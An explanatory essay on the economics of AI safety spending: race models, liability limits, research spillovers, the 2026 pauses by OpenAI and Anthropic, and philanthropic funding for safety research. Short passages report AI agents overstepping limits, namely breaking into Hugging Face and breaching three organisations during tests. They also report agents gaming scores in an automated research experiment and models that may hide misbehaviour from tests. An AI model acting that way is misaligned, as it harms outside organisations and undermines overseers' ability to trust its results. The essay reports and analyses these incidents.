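AI companies have three financial reasons to spend less on safety than the public would want. They would pay only part of the cost of a catastrophe, other companies get much of the benefit of their safety research, and they could lose business by slowing down. But customers already pay companies to prevent frequent, visible failures, so the neglected safety work probably concerns rare catastrophes and AI systems that nobody has built yet.

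### Losses beyond a company's assets

A company that causes more damage than it can pay for goes bankrupt, and its victims bear the rest. Its shareholders lose only what they invested. A $10 trillion disaster costs them no more than one that just bankrupts the company, so they gain nothing financially from a precaution that would cut the damage from $10 trillion to $5 trillion.

How much this matters depends on the size of the accident. Trout (2025) asked in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* whether AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. He found that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta easily could, while many startups could not. Using figures from mid-2025, he thought Anthropic might struggle, but by mid-2026 it had more than $120 billion in cash and short-term investments.

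Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that limited assets are not the main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident.

That seems right for a $20 billion accident, but the disasters that most worry safety researchers could be hundreds of times larger. At $10 million per life, the American deaths from Covid-19 alone were a loss of $13 trillion. Anthropic's cash would cover 1 percent of that. The Indian Express says the company could seek a $2 trillion valuation. Selling all of it at that price would cover 15 percent, but nobody would pay that much after such a disaster.

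A company may also avoid paying for harm because nobody can prove it was responsible. If a terrorist used three chatbots and a textbook to make a virus, a court might not hold any of the chatbots' developers liable. Governments may reduce a company's losses further by helping after a disaster. Trout notes that the companies responsible for the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill relied on the government's emergency services and funds, although he thinks they eventually paid for most of that help.

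Bearing only part of the harm does not always distort a company's decisions, because the company also receives only part of the benefit. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when a company without rivals would release a product at the right time for society. The condition is:

harm to others / company's liability = customers' benefit / company's profit

Suppose customers gain $3 from a product, beyond what they pay, for every $1 of profit. The company then has the right incentives when choosing a release date if it pays for a quarter of any harm, since it also gets a quarter of the total benefit. But when it decides how much to spend on making the product safer, it pays the whole cost and still gets only a quarter of the benefit.

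If a company caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue it. Extinction would also kill the company's owners and staff, so they have a strong personal reason to prevent it. But their lives are a tiny fraction of the 8.2 billion at stake. If they considered only themselves, they might accept a risk that everyone else would reject, in exchange for a large fortune.

### Research that rivals can use

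Even a company that had to pay for all the damage it caused could spend too little on safety research, because ideas spread easily and research costs the same however many companies use the results. Trout thinks this leads companies to neglect exploratory research in particular. Small improvements to established methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, mostly benefit the company that makes them. Companies keep much less of the benefit from developing new ways to test for dangerous abilities, or to safely use a model that may be working against its operators.

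If one company's accident would hurt the whole industry, every company gains when its rivals become safer, so a company may prefer to publish its safety findings rather than keep them secret. This shared risk is a much weaker reason to pay for the research, since a company can save money by waiting for a rival to do it. Spillovers can therefore keep safety budgets low even in an industry that publishes a lot of safety research.

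Suppose a company could develop a method for catching people who use its model to build weapons. The method would lower the company's chance of causing a $500 billion disaster by one in 5,000. In such a disaster, the company would lose everything it has, which is $100 billion. Four rivals could copy the method, and each would lower its own chance by the same amount.

| Who benefits | Expected loss avoided |
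|---|---|
| The company, if it can lose at most $100 billion | $20 million |
| The company, if it had to pay for all the harm | $100 million |
| Society, if only this company uses the method | $100 million |
| Society, if the four rivals use it too | $500 million |

If the method cost $40 million, the company would reject it, because it would save itself only $20 million. Society would lose a project worth at least $100 million. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would accept the method at that price. But if the method cost $200 million, even a fully liable company would reject it, because it would save only $100 million. The other $400 million of benefit would come from its rivals' use of the method.

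### A race between teams

Competition can make AI development dangerous even without these two problems. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. No team can escape the harm from a disaster, and there is no safety research to share, so teams take risks only because they want to beat each other.

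In the model, each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. When e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

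In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Taking the win from a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But a team that would have won anyway is now more likely to cause a disaster. With n equally placed teams, each has a 1 in n chance of winning, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

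s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With μ at 2 and e at 1, teams in a two-team race choose complete safety. In a five-team race, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. A higher μ makes everyone safer because skill then matters more than skipping precautions.

Information about teams' capabilities increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team takes risks when the second strongest is close behind. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

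| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| 5 | 1 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 percent | 44 percent | 45 percent |

Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. A larger group is more likely to include a strong team, which can win without taking risks. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

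AI companies are probably closest to the last column, because public tests show roughly how their best systems compare. The danger in the model comes from knowing about capability, so it gives no reason to keep safety budgets secret. The model is very simple. It assumes that there is only one winner and that every precaution slows a team down, although some real precautions also improve the product.

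Experiments with people give this idea some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they reacted to their opponent's previous choices. This shows only that people can behave this way, because a company's board has more to lose than the participants did and more time to think.

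Researchers disagree about how the number of competitors affects recklessness. In a model by Polborn (2025), a second competitor creates the danger, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. A year later, Polborn and two colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a different model.

### Why companies race when they expect to lose

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When more companies split the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

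The assumption that speed and safety compete for resources seems reasonable for AI companies. Gan quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool."

When enough companies are racing to build AGI, they all keep going even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Suppose the winner gains $10 billion if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe costs every company $50 billion, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent whoever wins. The winner expects to lose $8 billion, and a company that stays out expects to lose $15 billion. Every company would prefer that nobody raced, but if another company is going to race, each would rather win than stay out.

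A rule that slows every company can serve a company's interests even when slowing down alone would not. This could explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology they warn about, a point Bueno de Mesquita makes in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The executives may also be sincerely worried about the public, which would lead them to ask for the same rule.

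In this model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also reduces the danger when there are few companies, because each can then spend more on safety as well as speed, but increases the danger when there are many.

### Putting the forces together

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for racing in a model of three AI companies. Each company chooses how much of its compute to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three, and finishing early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize.

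Slowing down reduces the risk in this model because safety knowledge keeps growing in the meantime. It also postpones profits. If one rule covered all three companies, it would be worth waiting another month whenever that reduced the cumulative risk by at least 0.25 percent, which is the monthly discount rate. A company acting alone waits only if the reduction is much larger:

Required reduction = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

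Here N is the number of companies, r is the discount rate, κ is how much an early finish improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is 0.75 percent, because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates. The second term, the value of getting ahead of rivals, is 7.5 percent. A month of delay must therefore remove about 33 times as much risk to be worthwhile for a racing company as to be worthwhile for the industry as a whole.

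| Situation in Gan's model | Compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| Finishing early doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33 percent | 12 percent |
| Each company counts all the danger it creates | 3.1 percent | 33 percent |
| One rule for all three companies | 0.06 percent | 6 percent |
| Two racing companies | 11 percent | 53 percent |
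| Four or five racing companies | 95 percent | 81 percent |

Competition and the shared danger are separate reasons for companies to race, but each makes the other worse, so removing either greatly reduces the risk. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives every advantage of speed three times as much weight relative to the danger.

These percentages depend on illustrative inputs and are not forecasts. The 75 percent risk comes from another group's worked example, and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the companies would spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research. The common rule also accounts only for the companies' joint profits, not for what customers would lose if research nearly stopped. Competition for the prize explains 65 percent of the extra risk from racing, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the forces. The figure falls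 to 44 percent if the starting risk is 25 percent.

Gan's model is mainly about speed, since it fixes safety research at 5 percent of compute. When Gan raises the safety share to 25 percent for every company, the companies respond by increasing capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute. The risk still falls, from 75 to about 54 percent, but racing undoes part of the benefit.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues disagree with Gan about what one careful company can achieve. They find that if a company can convincingly commit to safety, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's main case, a small step back by one company does not affect its rivals, and a larger one slows them only partly.

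### How valuable it is to be first

All these race models depend on a large reward for being ahead. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect one. Users' questions and corrections provide data for improving a model. A company with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. Customers also may not want to switch systems after theirs has learned how they work.

A critique in Lawfare argues that a company's lead in AI doesn't last because companies quickly copy and reverse-engineer each other's AI, so racing ahead often helps competitors. The critique also notes that AI products have few of the network effects that keep people on a social network their friends use.

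If that is right, the pressure to race should be weaker than many executives believe. In Gan's model, halving the importance of finishing early cuts the risk from 75 to 49 percent. If every company immediately published its capability findings, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Copying can therefore reduce the pressure to race, even though companies are less willing to pay for safety research that others can copy.

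Executives' decisions depend on how much they believe they stand to gain. Trout points out that leaders of AI companies describe AGI as one of the most important events in history. Startups also risk losing investors if growth slows. Their managers may think falling behind is much more likely to make the company fail than a lawsuit over a catastrophe.

Competition can sometimes make companies too cautious. In Choi and colleagues' model, two companies each decide whether to release a product now or keep testing it. Their products are similar, so when one company releases its product and shows whether it is safe, the other learns about its own. When the danger is low, both may release too soon. When it is moderate, each may wait for the other to take the risk, even if they would earn more in total by both releasing. When it is high, neither releases. The knowledge spillover in this model delays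 products, whereas other spillovers reduce research.

### The promise and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the revised policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The revision is what one would expect from Gan's model. A company that paused alone would lose ground, while its rivals would continue to endanger everyone. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic says in its draft prospectus that new models bring in customers and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive. Mowshowitz concludes from the public filing that Anthropic will not slow the development of its most advanced models unless the whole industry does.

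The new condition specifically concerns Anthropic's lead, which suggests that competition contributed to the revision. This isn't proof, because a company that wanted to drop an expensive promise for other reasons could also blame its rivals.

Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work anyway. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training and moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

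The pauses show that companies can put safety ahead of speed, but they are consistent with the race models. Even in Gan's model, a short pause only slightly lowers a company's chance of winning. If three companies are level and one finishes two weeks late, its chance falls from 33.3 to 32.6 percent. A year's pause would lower it to about 17 percent.

The victims were also real organisations that could complain, sue or stop doing business with the company responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore bore more of the cost than they would from a small increase in the chance of a distant catastrophe. Their response is good evidence that they react to visible harm, but much weaker evidence that they would pause over a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

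It may also have mattered that both had incidents at about the same time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies that choose how fast to develop AI as safety improves. In the model, companies with equal capabilities may both pause without government intervention if they have gone only slightly beyond what is safe, but both race if they have gone much further, because each further step adds less risk than the one before. Racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety improves almost as fast as capability.

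The 150 engineers were nearly 3 percent of Anthropic's staff, and they outnumbered the 119 safety staff in Glass.ai's disputed count. But customers want reliability and privacy, and much security work protects the business, so Anthropic would probably have had good commercial reasons to move many of these engineers even if nobody had worried about a catastrophe.

### Safety that customers pay for

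The best argument against the view that companies underinvest in safety is that unsafe products are bad for business. A bank won't let a chatbot that invents account numbers handle payments. A company that solved the problem of false answers would win many such customers, so AI companies have a strong reason to work on it. Trout finds little sign that companies neglect frequent, minor failures of this kind. Buyers can see many of these failures themselves or read about them in reviews.

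Some safety methods, such as training on people's ratings, also improve the product. Tools that show why a model misbehaves could help a company find ordinary faults as well as signs of deception. The more a method helps sales, the less it matters that the company ignores the benefit to everyone else.

A serious accident could also reduce sales for years. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies faced a backlash from the public and regulators. They realised that one careless operator could ruin business for all of them, and set up an organisation to inspect each other's plants. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation, but thinks it depended on regulators who could take away a company's licence.

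AI companies have a similar reason to avoid an accident that would turn the public against the whole industry. But careful companies would suffer much of that damage, so a careless company would bear only part of the harm it caused. And the nuclear companies set up their organisation only after an accident had happened.

Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to do some safety work but only a weak one to do the rest. They do not publish separate budgets for each kind of work, so the gaps in the table are based on judgments about who would benefit from it.

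| Safety work | Why a company would pay for it | Probable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing false answers and deleted files | Customers notice these failures quickly | Small |
| Protecting customer data and model files | Theft directly harms the company | Small, except against the most capable attackers |
| Making models refuse dangerous requests | It avoids scandals and lawsuits | Moderate, because wrongly refused requests annoy customers |
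| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | It may reveal a serious problem early | Larger when testing delays a release |
| Learning to control much more capable systems | It brings little revenue today | Large |
| Research that mainly makes rivals safer | It protects the industry's reputation | Large |

A survey of machine-learning researchers gives this division some support. About 70 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the question also listed biased AI decisions as an example, about as many wanted a higher priority, but fewer said "much more". Trout infers that researchers consider catastrophic risks especially neglected. The survey measures opinions, not companies' budgets, and Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in these risks. But his conclusion fits companies' incentives, because preventing a rare disaster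 brings in few customers and a company can go years without finding out that it did too little.

Some of the neglected safety work may become profitable later. If companies start selling systems that run factories or laboratories without supervision, customers will want proof that they can control those systems. But research that takes ten years may finish too late if companies wait for that demand before starting it.

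### Disbelief and a shortage of projects

A company may spend little on safety because its leaders think the danger is small. Someone who shares Yann LeCun's estimate that the chance of extinction from AI is below 0.01 percent would see little reason to spend billions preventing it, even if the company were liable for every death. This explanation fits some companies better than Anthropic, which tells investors that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence.

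Leaders who take the danger seriously can still be too confident in their own precautions. Trout notes that startup founders tend to be unusually optimistic and willing to take risks. Competition can also put the most optimistic founder in the lead. If the true risk is 5 percent and five companies estimate it at between 1 and 10 percent, the company with the 1 percent estimate has the fewest doubts about moving fast. That company could take the lead even if all five cared only about the public good.

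A shortage of good projects would also keep spending low. Many questions about controlling future systems are hard to study before those systems exist, and few people have the training to try. If this shortage were the main limit, however, companies should readily fund the good proposals they receive. OpenAI's leaders reportedly refused the superalignment team's requests for more chips, so that team apparently had more ideas than it had the compute to test, although one team's experience may not be typical.

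Outsiders cannot easily tell these explanations apart. The events of July 2026 may have changed executives' beliefs about the danger, but they also strengthened the incentive to address it. A rule that applied to every company would be a better test. If the rule raised spending without changing executives' estimates of the risk, incentives had probably been holding spending back. If companies complied by funding weak research, the shortage of good projects was probably at least as important.

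### Biotechnology companies

The limit on losses matters even more in biotechnology, because many of the companies are small. Specialised synthetic biology companies raised $696 million in 2025, by New Market Pitch's count, which would cover about 0.005 percent of the $13 trillion loss from a pandemic like Covid-19. Spillovers apply too, since rivals could copy a better way to contain engineered microbes or screen DNA orders. Race models fit less well. Armstrong and colleagues say their model can describe any technology in which the first to succeed gains a large advantage. Two companies seeking a patent on the same drug are in that position, but biotechnology companies make many different products, so no single race drives the whole industry. Among DNA suppliers, price competition may be the bigger problem, because a company that checks its orders more strictly has higher costs and may lose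 impatient customers.

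## More grants and more safety researchers

Donors and governments could pay for the safety research that companies neglect, and outside funding may more than triple in 2026. The field can probably use much of this money, but good research will grow more slowly than budgets because experienced researchers, founders and grantmakers are scarcer than money. AI systems can already do some of the research, so part of the shortage is shifting to computing power and people who can check the results.

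Absorptive capacity is how much extra money a field can spend well, given its people, organisations and ideas. If donors doubled the budget of a field with a fixed number of researchers, salaries might double while the amount of research stayed the same.

### How fast the field can grow

In 2025 funders committed more than $30 million to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that looks for weaknesses in AI systems. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is fast for a research group, because half of the staff would be new. If the whole field doubled its staff while funding rose from $566 million to $1.85 billion, funding per person would still rise by 63 percent.

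Some of that increase could be useful, since a researcher with a bigger computing budget can run experiments that were too expensive before. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to consider larger computing budgets, and higher salaries to compete for staff. It also thinks money received now is worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

Donated computing is still small compared with what companies have. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing worth $50 million a year, about 7 percent of the $700 million that Anthropic's safety computing might cost.

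Funding alone cannot give safety researchers access to the most capable models, which companies often use internally before releasing them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two METR researchers investigate at its offices for six days, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Philanthropy had funded Redwood's growth, but its researcher still needed OpenAI's permission to investigate.

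### Training and mentors

Newcomers to research usually learn from someone more experienced, so the number of mentors limits how fast a field can grow. A simple formula shows how:

Yearly growth = m × t × q − d

Here m is the share of researchers who can mentor, t is the number of trainees each mentor takes per year, q is the share of trainees who stay in the field, and d is the share of researchers who leave each year. If a fifth of researchers can mentor, each mentor takes two trainees a year, 60 percent of trainees stay, and 10 percent of researchers leave each year, the field grows by 14 percent a year.

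Grants for more training places could double the number of trainees per mentor. Growth would rise to 38 percent if the training stayed as good. But each trainee would get half as much of the mentor's time, and if only 40 percent of trainees then stayed in the field, growth would be 22 percent. Grants cannot quickly increase the share of people who can mentor, because a beginner may need years to become one of them.

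MATS, a research fellowship, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months. It has trained several hundred people since 2021 and reports that roughly four in five of its earlier graduates work on AI safety. Some of them would have entered the field anyway, so the programme added fewer researchers than that. FAR.AI plans to support more than 20 fellows a year, more than the number of researchers it had when it announced the plan.

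The cost per person depends on what counts as training. BlueDot Impact, which began by running courses on AI safety, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, according to Manifund. The average grant, about $7,200, might pay for a short project or a trip to a conference. BlueDot's career-change grants generally start at $20,000 and can reach $200,000. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new safety organisations, offers up to $500,000 for a career change.

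A budget of $100 million would pay for 1,000 people to move into safety research at $100,000 each. Mentors would be harder to find than the money, since 1,000 newcomers would need 500 of them if each mentor took two.

Many graduates take jobs on safety teams at AI companies, which then get researchers whose training a donor has paid for. Their work there can still reduce risk, because company staff can work on models that outsiders never see. But a programme meant to build independent research should report how many graduates join companies separately from how many work on safety.

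### Competing with company pay

Government institutes pay less than AI companies for similar skills. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000 (a little over $180,000). Anthropic's advertised salaries for safety researchers often exceeded $300,000, not counting shares. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has said that the British and American institutes struggle to keep their staff, according to TNW.

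Some nonprofits now offer salaries closer to those at companies. According to Manifund, the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advertised two engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000 in 2026, but a product manager job at only $100,000 to $150,000. Schmidt Sciences offers $160,000 for research fellowships in 2027, and AI safety is one of its priority subjects for them.

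Nonprofits cannot match the shares that Anthropic's employees hold. The company's stock market debut valued it at $1.5 trillion, and many employees will become millionaires as they sell, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many of them cannot sell most of their shares until the spring of 2027 and may be reluctant to leave before then. Afterwards, some will be rich enough to take a much lower salary. Coefficient Giving thinks many people at frontier companies could do more good by starting their own projects.

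Whether higher nonprofit pay increases safety research depends on where the new staff come from. A nonprofit that hires from a capability team adds a safety researcher and may slow capability research slightly. If it hires from a company's safety team instead, it only moves existing safety work, perhaps to a place with less computing power and no access to unreleased models. That may still be worthwhile if the researcher can publish results that the company would have kept private.

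### Looking for founders

Coefficient Giving opened *Project Tailwind* in September 2026 to find people to start ambitious AI safety organisations. It compares AI with industries that already have separate safety bodies, such as accident investigators in aviation and independent auditors in finance. It wants founders who care more about solving big problems than making large profits, because markets will not pay for much of this work. Coefficient is also using talent scouts, paying a reward for successful referrals, and holding events where founders can present their plans.

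Tailwind's first level of funding is $200,000 to $2 million, enough for a small team to test an idea. The second is $2 million to $20 million, and the last is $20 million to more than $200 million. The upper end of the last level is larger than Coefficient's biggest AI safety grant so far, the $160 million for Resolution, and more than twice what the field's three main funders gave in 2023.

Funders can spend money quickly by making large grants to a few proven organisations. Redwood received $36.6 million in November 2025, and its latest two-year grant is about twice as large. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Established organisations have managers and a record of results, but giving them most of the funding could leave new ideas without support.

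Other programmes focus on starting new groups. Catalyze Impact took eleven through its first incubation programme in the winter of 2024–25, and several soon received initial funding. Halcyon reports launching 30 organisations and companies, which went on to raise $500 million. That total shows that investors wanted to fund them, but it doesn't measure how much safety research they produced.

Small grants are much cheaper. Manifund reports that in 2026 a new initiative called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for $1 million in grants. Its reviewers endorsed 91 and funded 33, at about $30,000 each. If all 33 were among those endorsed, the other 58 would have cost less than $1.8 million at the same average. Donors could fund every promising small project in such a round and barely affect the billion-dollar totals. Spending billions well requires organisations that can each use millions.

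The speed of grant decisions also matters to someone considering whether to leave a job. BlueDot takes five days on average to decide on its smallest grants. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's planned institute 12 days after their first conversation. Funders that decide quickly will make more mistakes, but a mistaken $10,000 grant costs little, and a researcher who waits six months for an answer may accept a company job instead.

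### Prizes and investments

A prize lets a funder pay for a result without first choosing who should produce it. SFF has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which frontier AI companies would check each other for risks before releasing a model. SFF's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, will provide at least $5 million.

But a team needs money before it can win, so SFF will also consider grants to prepare inspections. Prizes for finished research help only people who could afford to do the research before being paid. One small fund has paid $75,000 in such prizes for work on corrigibility, which concerns AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off.

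Donors can also invest in companies that sell safety tools. The Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund invests $100,000 in a startup in exchange for future shares, priced as if the company were worth no more than $10 million. This would give the fund roughly 1 percent of the company before later investors dilute it. Halcyon invests up to $5 million, and sometimes much more.

A successful safety company can grow on sales instead of applying for grants every year. But it will tend to build what customers want, such as tools that stop a chatbot from revealing private data. Research on controlling systems that nobody sells yet will still need grants, for the same reasons that AI companies neglect it.

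### Too few people to choose grants

To give money away well, grantmakers read applications, look for founders, check whether teams can do what they promise and help design projects. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world did this work. If they handled all of the $1.85 billion expected in 2026, each would direct an average of $31 million to $62 million that year.

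Manifund's staff estimates allow a comparison between funders. They include people in operations and communications, so the amount per grantmaker is higher.

| Funder | Expected 2026 | Staff for AI safety | Money per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1B | 75 | $13M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250M | 3 | $83M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200M | 18 | $11M |
| Macroscopic | $100M | 11 | $9M |
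| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64M | 10 | $6M |
| All 13 funders in Manifund's table | $1.85B | about 140 | $13M |

The OpenAI Foundation's figure counts only the three people it had publicly named. SFF also relies on part-time recommenders, 12 of them in 2026.

*Grantmaking for AI safety*, from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, warns that much of the new money might take years to spend because grantmakers are scarce. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its main funder and the author's former employer. Coefficient wants to recruit more grantmakers, so the warning also serves as an advertisement. But the staff numbers support the warning, and Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on increasing its impact.

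Grantmakers have disagreed about whether they also lack good proposals. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy before it became Coefficient Giving, once acknowledged that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its funding. But he said his team had looked for what it was missing and found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving said there were more promising projects than people to work on them. Both can be true, because an idea is not ready for funding until someone capable agrees to lead it.

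If donors already have more money than they can place well, another donation may go unspent. The donation is more useful if the donor brings new people to evaluate projects or lets others choose the grants. SFF gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for fast grants. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began.

### AI agents as safety researchers

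In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI agents could replace some human research labour. Nine agents based on its Claude model worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. This resembles the problem people would face in training future systems that know more than they do.

The experiment measured how much of the strong model's ability the weak teacher could bring out:

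Gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best possible student − teacher)

Each term is a test score, and the best possible student is the strong model trained on correct answers. A result of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it matched the best possible student. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week with existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 after about 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

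The problem suited the agents because a computer could score each attempt immediately, so they could try many ideas and keep the best. They also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, which the researchers had to catch. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on a larger model of its own that people use, it found no statistically significant improvement.

The agents cost about $22 an hour. At $300,000 for 2,000 hours of work, a researcher costs $150 an hour. If every ten agent hours needed one hour of human checking, the full cost would be about $37 per agent hour. That is still cheap, but 800 agent hours would require 80 hours from a qualified person. Once agents are plentiful, a shortage of people able to check their work could limit the research more than a shortage of people able to do it.

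Chan and colleagues explain that checking may become harder because automated researchers can produce experiments and code faster than people can review them, and because people who no longer do the detailed work may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. But AI systems keep logs that are easier to inspect than a human researcher's memory, and other AI tools could search those logs for mistakes. This would reduce the human work, though somebody would still have to test whether the tools could be trusted.

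They also suspect that automation will help capability research more than safety research, because safety is harder to measure. A faster program or a higher exam score is easy to recognise, but a model that stops misbehaving during tests may have become safer or may have learned to hide the behaviour. If agents improve whatever has a clear score, progress on safety problems without one will fall behind.

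Anthropic's compute figures are weak evidence for the opposite, since safety's share of compute was about twice as high in AI-driven research as in all the company's research. But the figures measure how much computing the research used, and much of that computing may have gone to experiments that found little.

Automation changes what donors should fund. A computing grant used to help only if a team had enough researchers to design experiments, but with capable agents, a small team could use far more computing. Governments could give nonprofits time on public supercomputers, which would avoid some of the pay problem. Each large computing grant should also include money for checking results, especially for repeating them on models that the agents did not use to develop their methods.

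### Donors may replace company money

If a foundation pays for research that an AI company would have funded, the company can spend its own money elsewhere. Suppose donors give $10 million for better tests of dangerous abilities, and companies respond by cutting $4 million from their own testing budgets. Total safety spending then rises by only $6 million. If the companies use the $4 million to train more capable models, the benefit is even smaller.

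Nobody has measured how often this happens. It seems most likely for work that companies have good commercial reasons to do, such as preventing false answers. It is less likely for research on controlling systems much more capable than today's, where there may be little company spending to replace. Donors could also fund work that a company cannot credibly do itself, such as investigating its own accidents.

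Berger defends this last role. In a Semafor interview summarised by TNW, he said that philanthropy can build safeguards faster than governments and that "you don't necessarily want [AI companies] regulating themselves". He describes the funding as a stopgap until regulators are ready. But governments may see a working, privately funded system and put off building their own. A funder could reduce that risk by publishing its methods and training public officials to take over.

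Outside research can also increase company spending on safety. If independent researchers find a serious fault in a model, its developer has to pay to fix it or explain to customers why it hasn't done so. A company that knows outsiders may find such faults has more reason to look for them first.

### A few funders choose the research

When one organisation provides more than half of the expected money, its beliefs shape the field. Researchers can guess which projects Coefficient will like, and students may choose their subjects accordingly. Project Tailwind automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. That is reasonable for a fund with a stated purpose, but anyone who thinks present harms deserve more attention will have to find money elsewhere.

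SFF's 2026 round showed how unpredictable a small group of funders can be. Manifund reports that the round's Freedom Track received $31 million, though SFF had estimated $2 million to $4 million. SFF's chief executive later admitted that the process caused confusion and delays, and that SFF failed to process some applications its evaluators had recommended.

SFF now asks nine outside organisations for advice on disputed grants. One of them, FAR.AI, lists SFF among its funders. The panel cannot approve or veto anything, so this conflict of interest matters less than it would on a board, but it shows how hard it is to find expert advisers who do not depend on the same funders.

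More funders would help only if they made different choices. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, for example, both give through SFF and Lightcone Commons as well as separately. The Astralis Foundation is more independent because it has well over a dozen donors, none dominant, and accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Public grants could broaden the field further if scientists from outside the usual safety organisations reviewed the proposals.

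Concentrated funding also has advantages. A large funder can commit $160 million to one organisation without spending a year assembling partners, and it can support unpopular research that a committee would reject. It seems sensible to keep that speed but give part of the money to evaluators who have no reason to share the main funder's views.

### Money from AI companies' success

Much of the future funding may come from people who became rich by building AI. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares, which were worth $112 billion when the company went public. Giving a tenth of that to AI safety over ten years would provide about $1.1 billion a year. WFTV also reports that Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund.

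Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that AI wealth could add about $37 billion a year to American philanthropy. Her calculation assumes that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for charity and spend 10 percent of it each year. Most of the money may go to causes other than safety, and a large fall in share prices would reduce the total.

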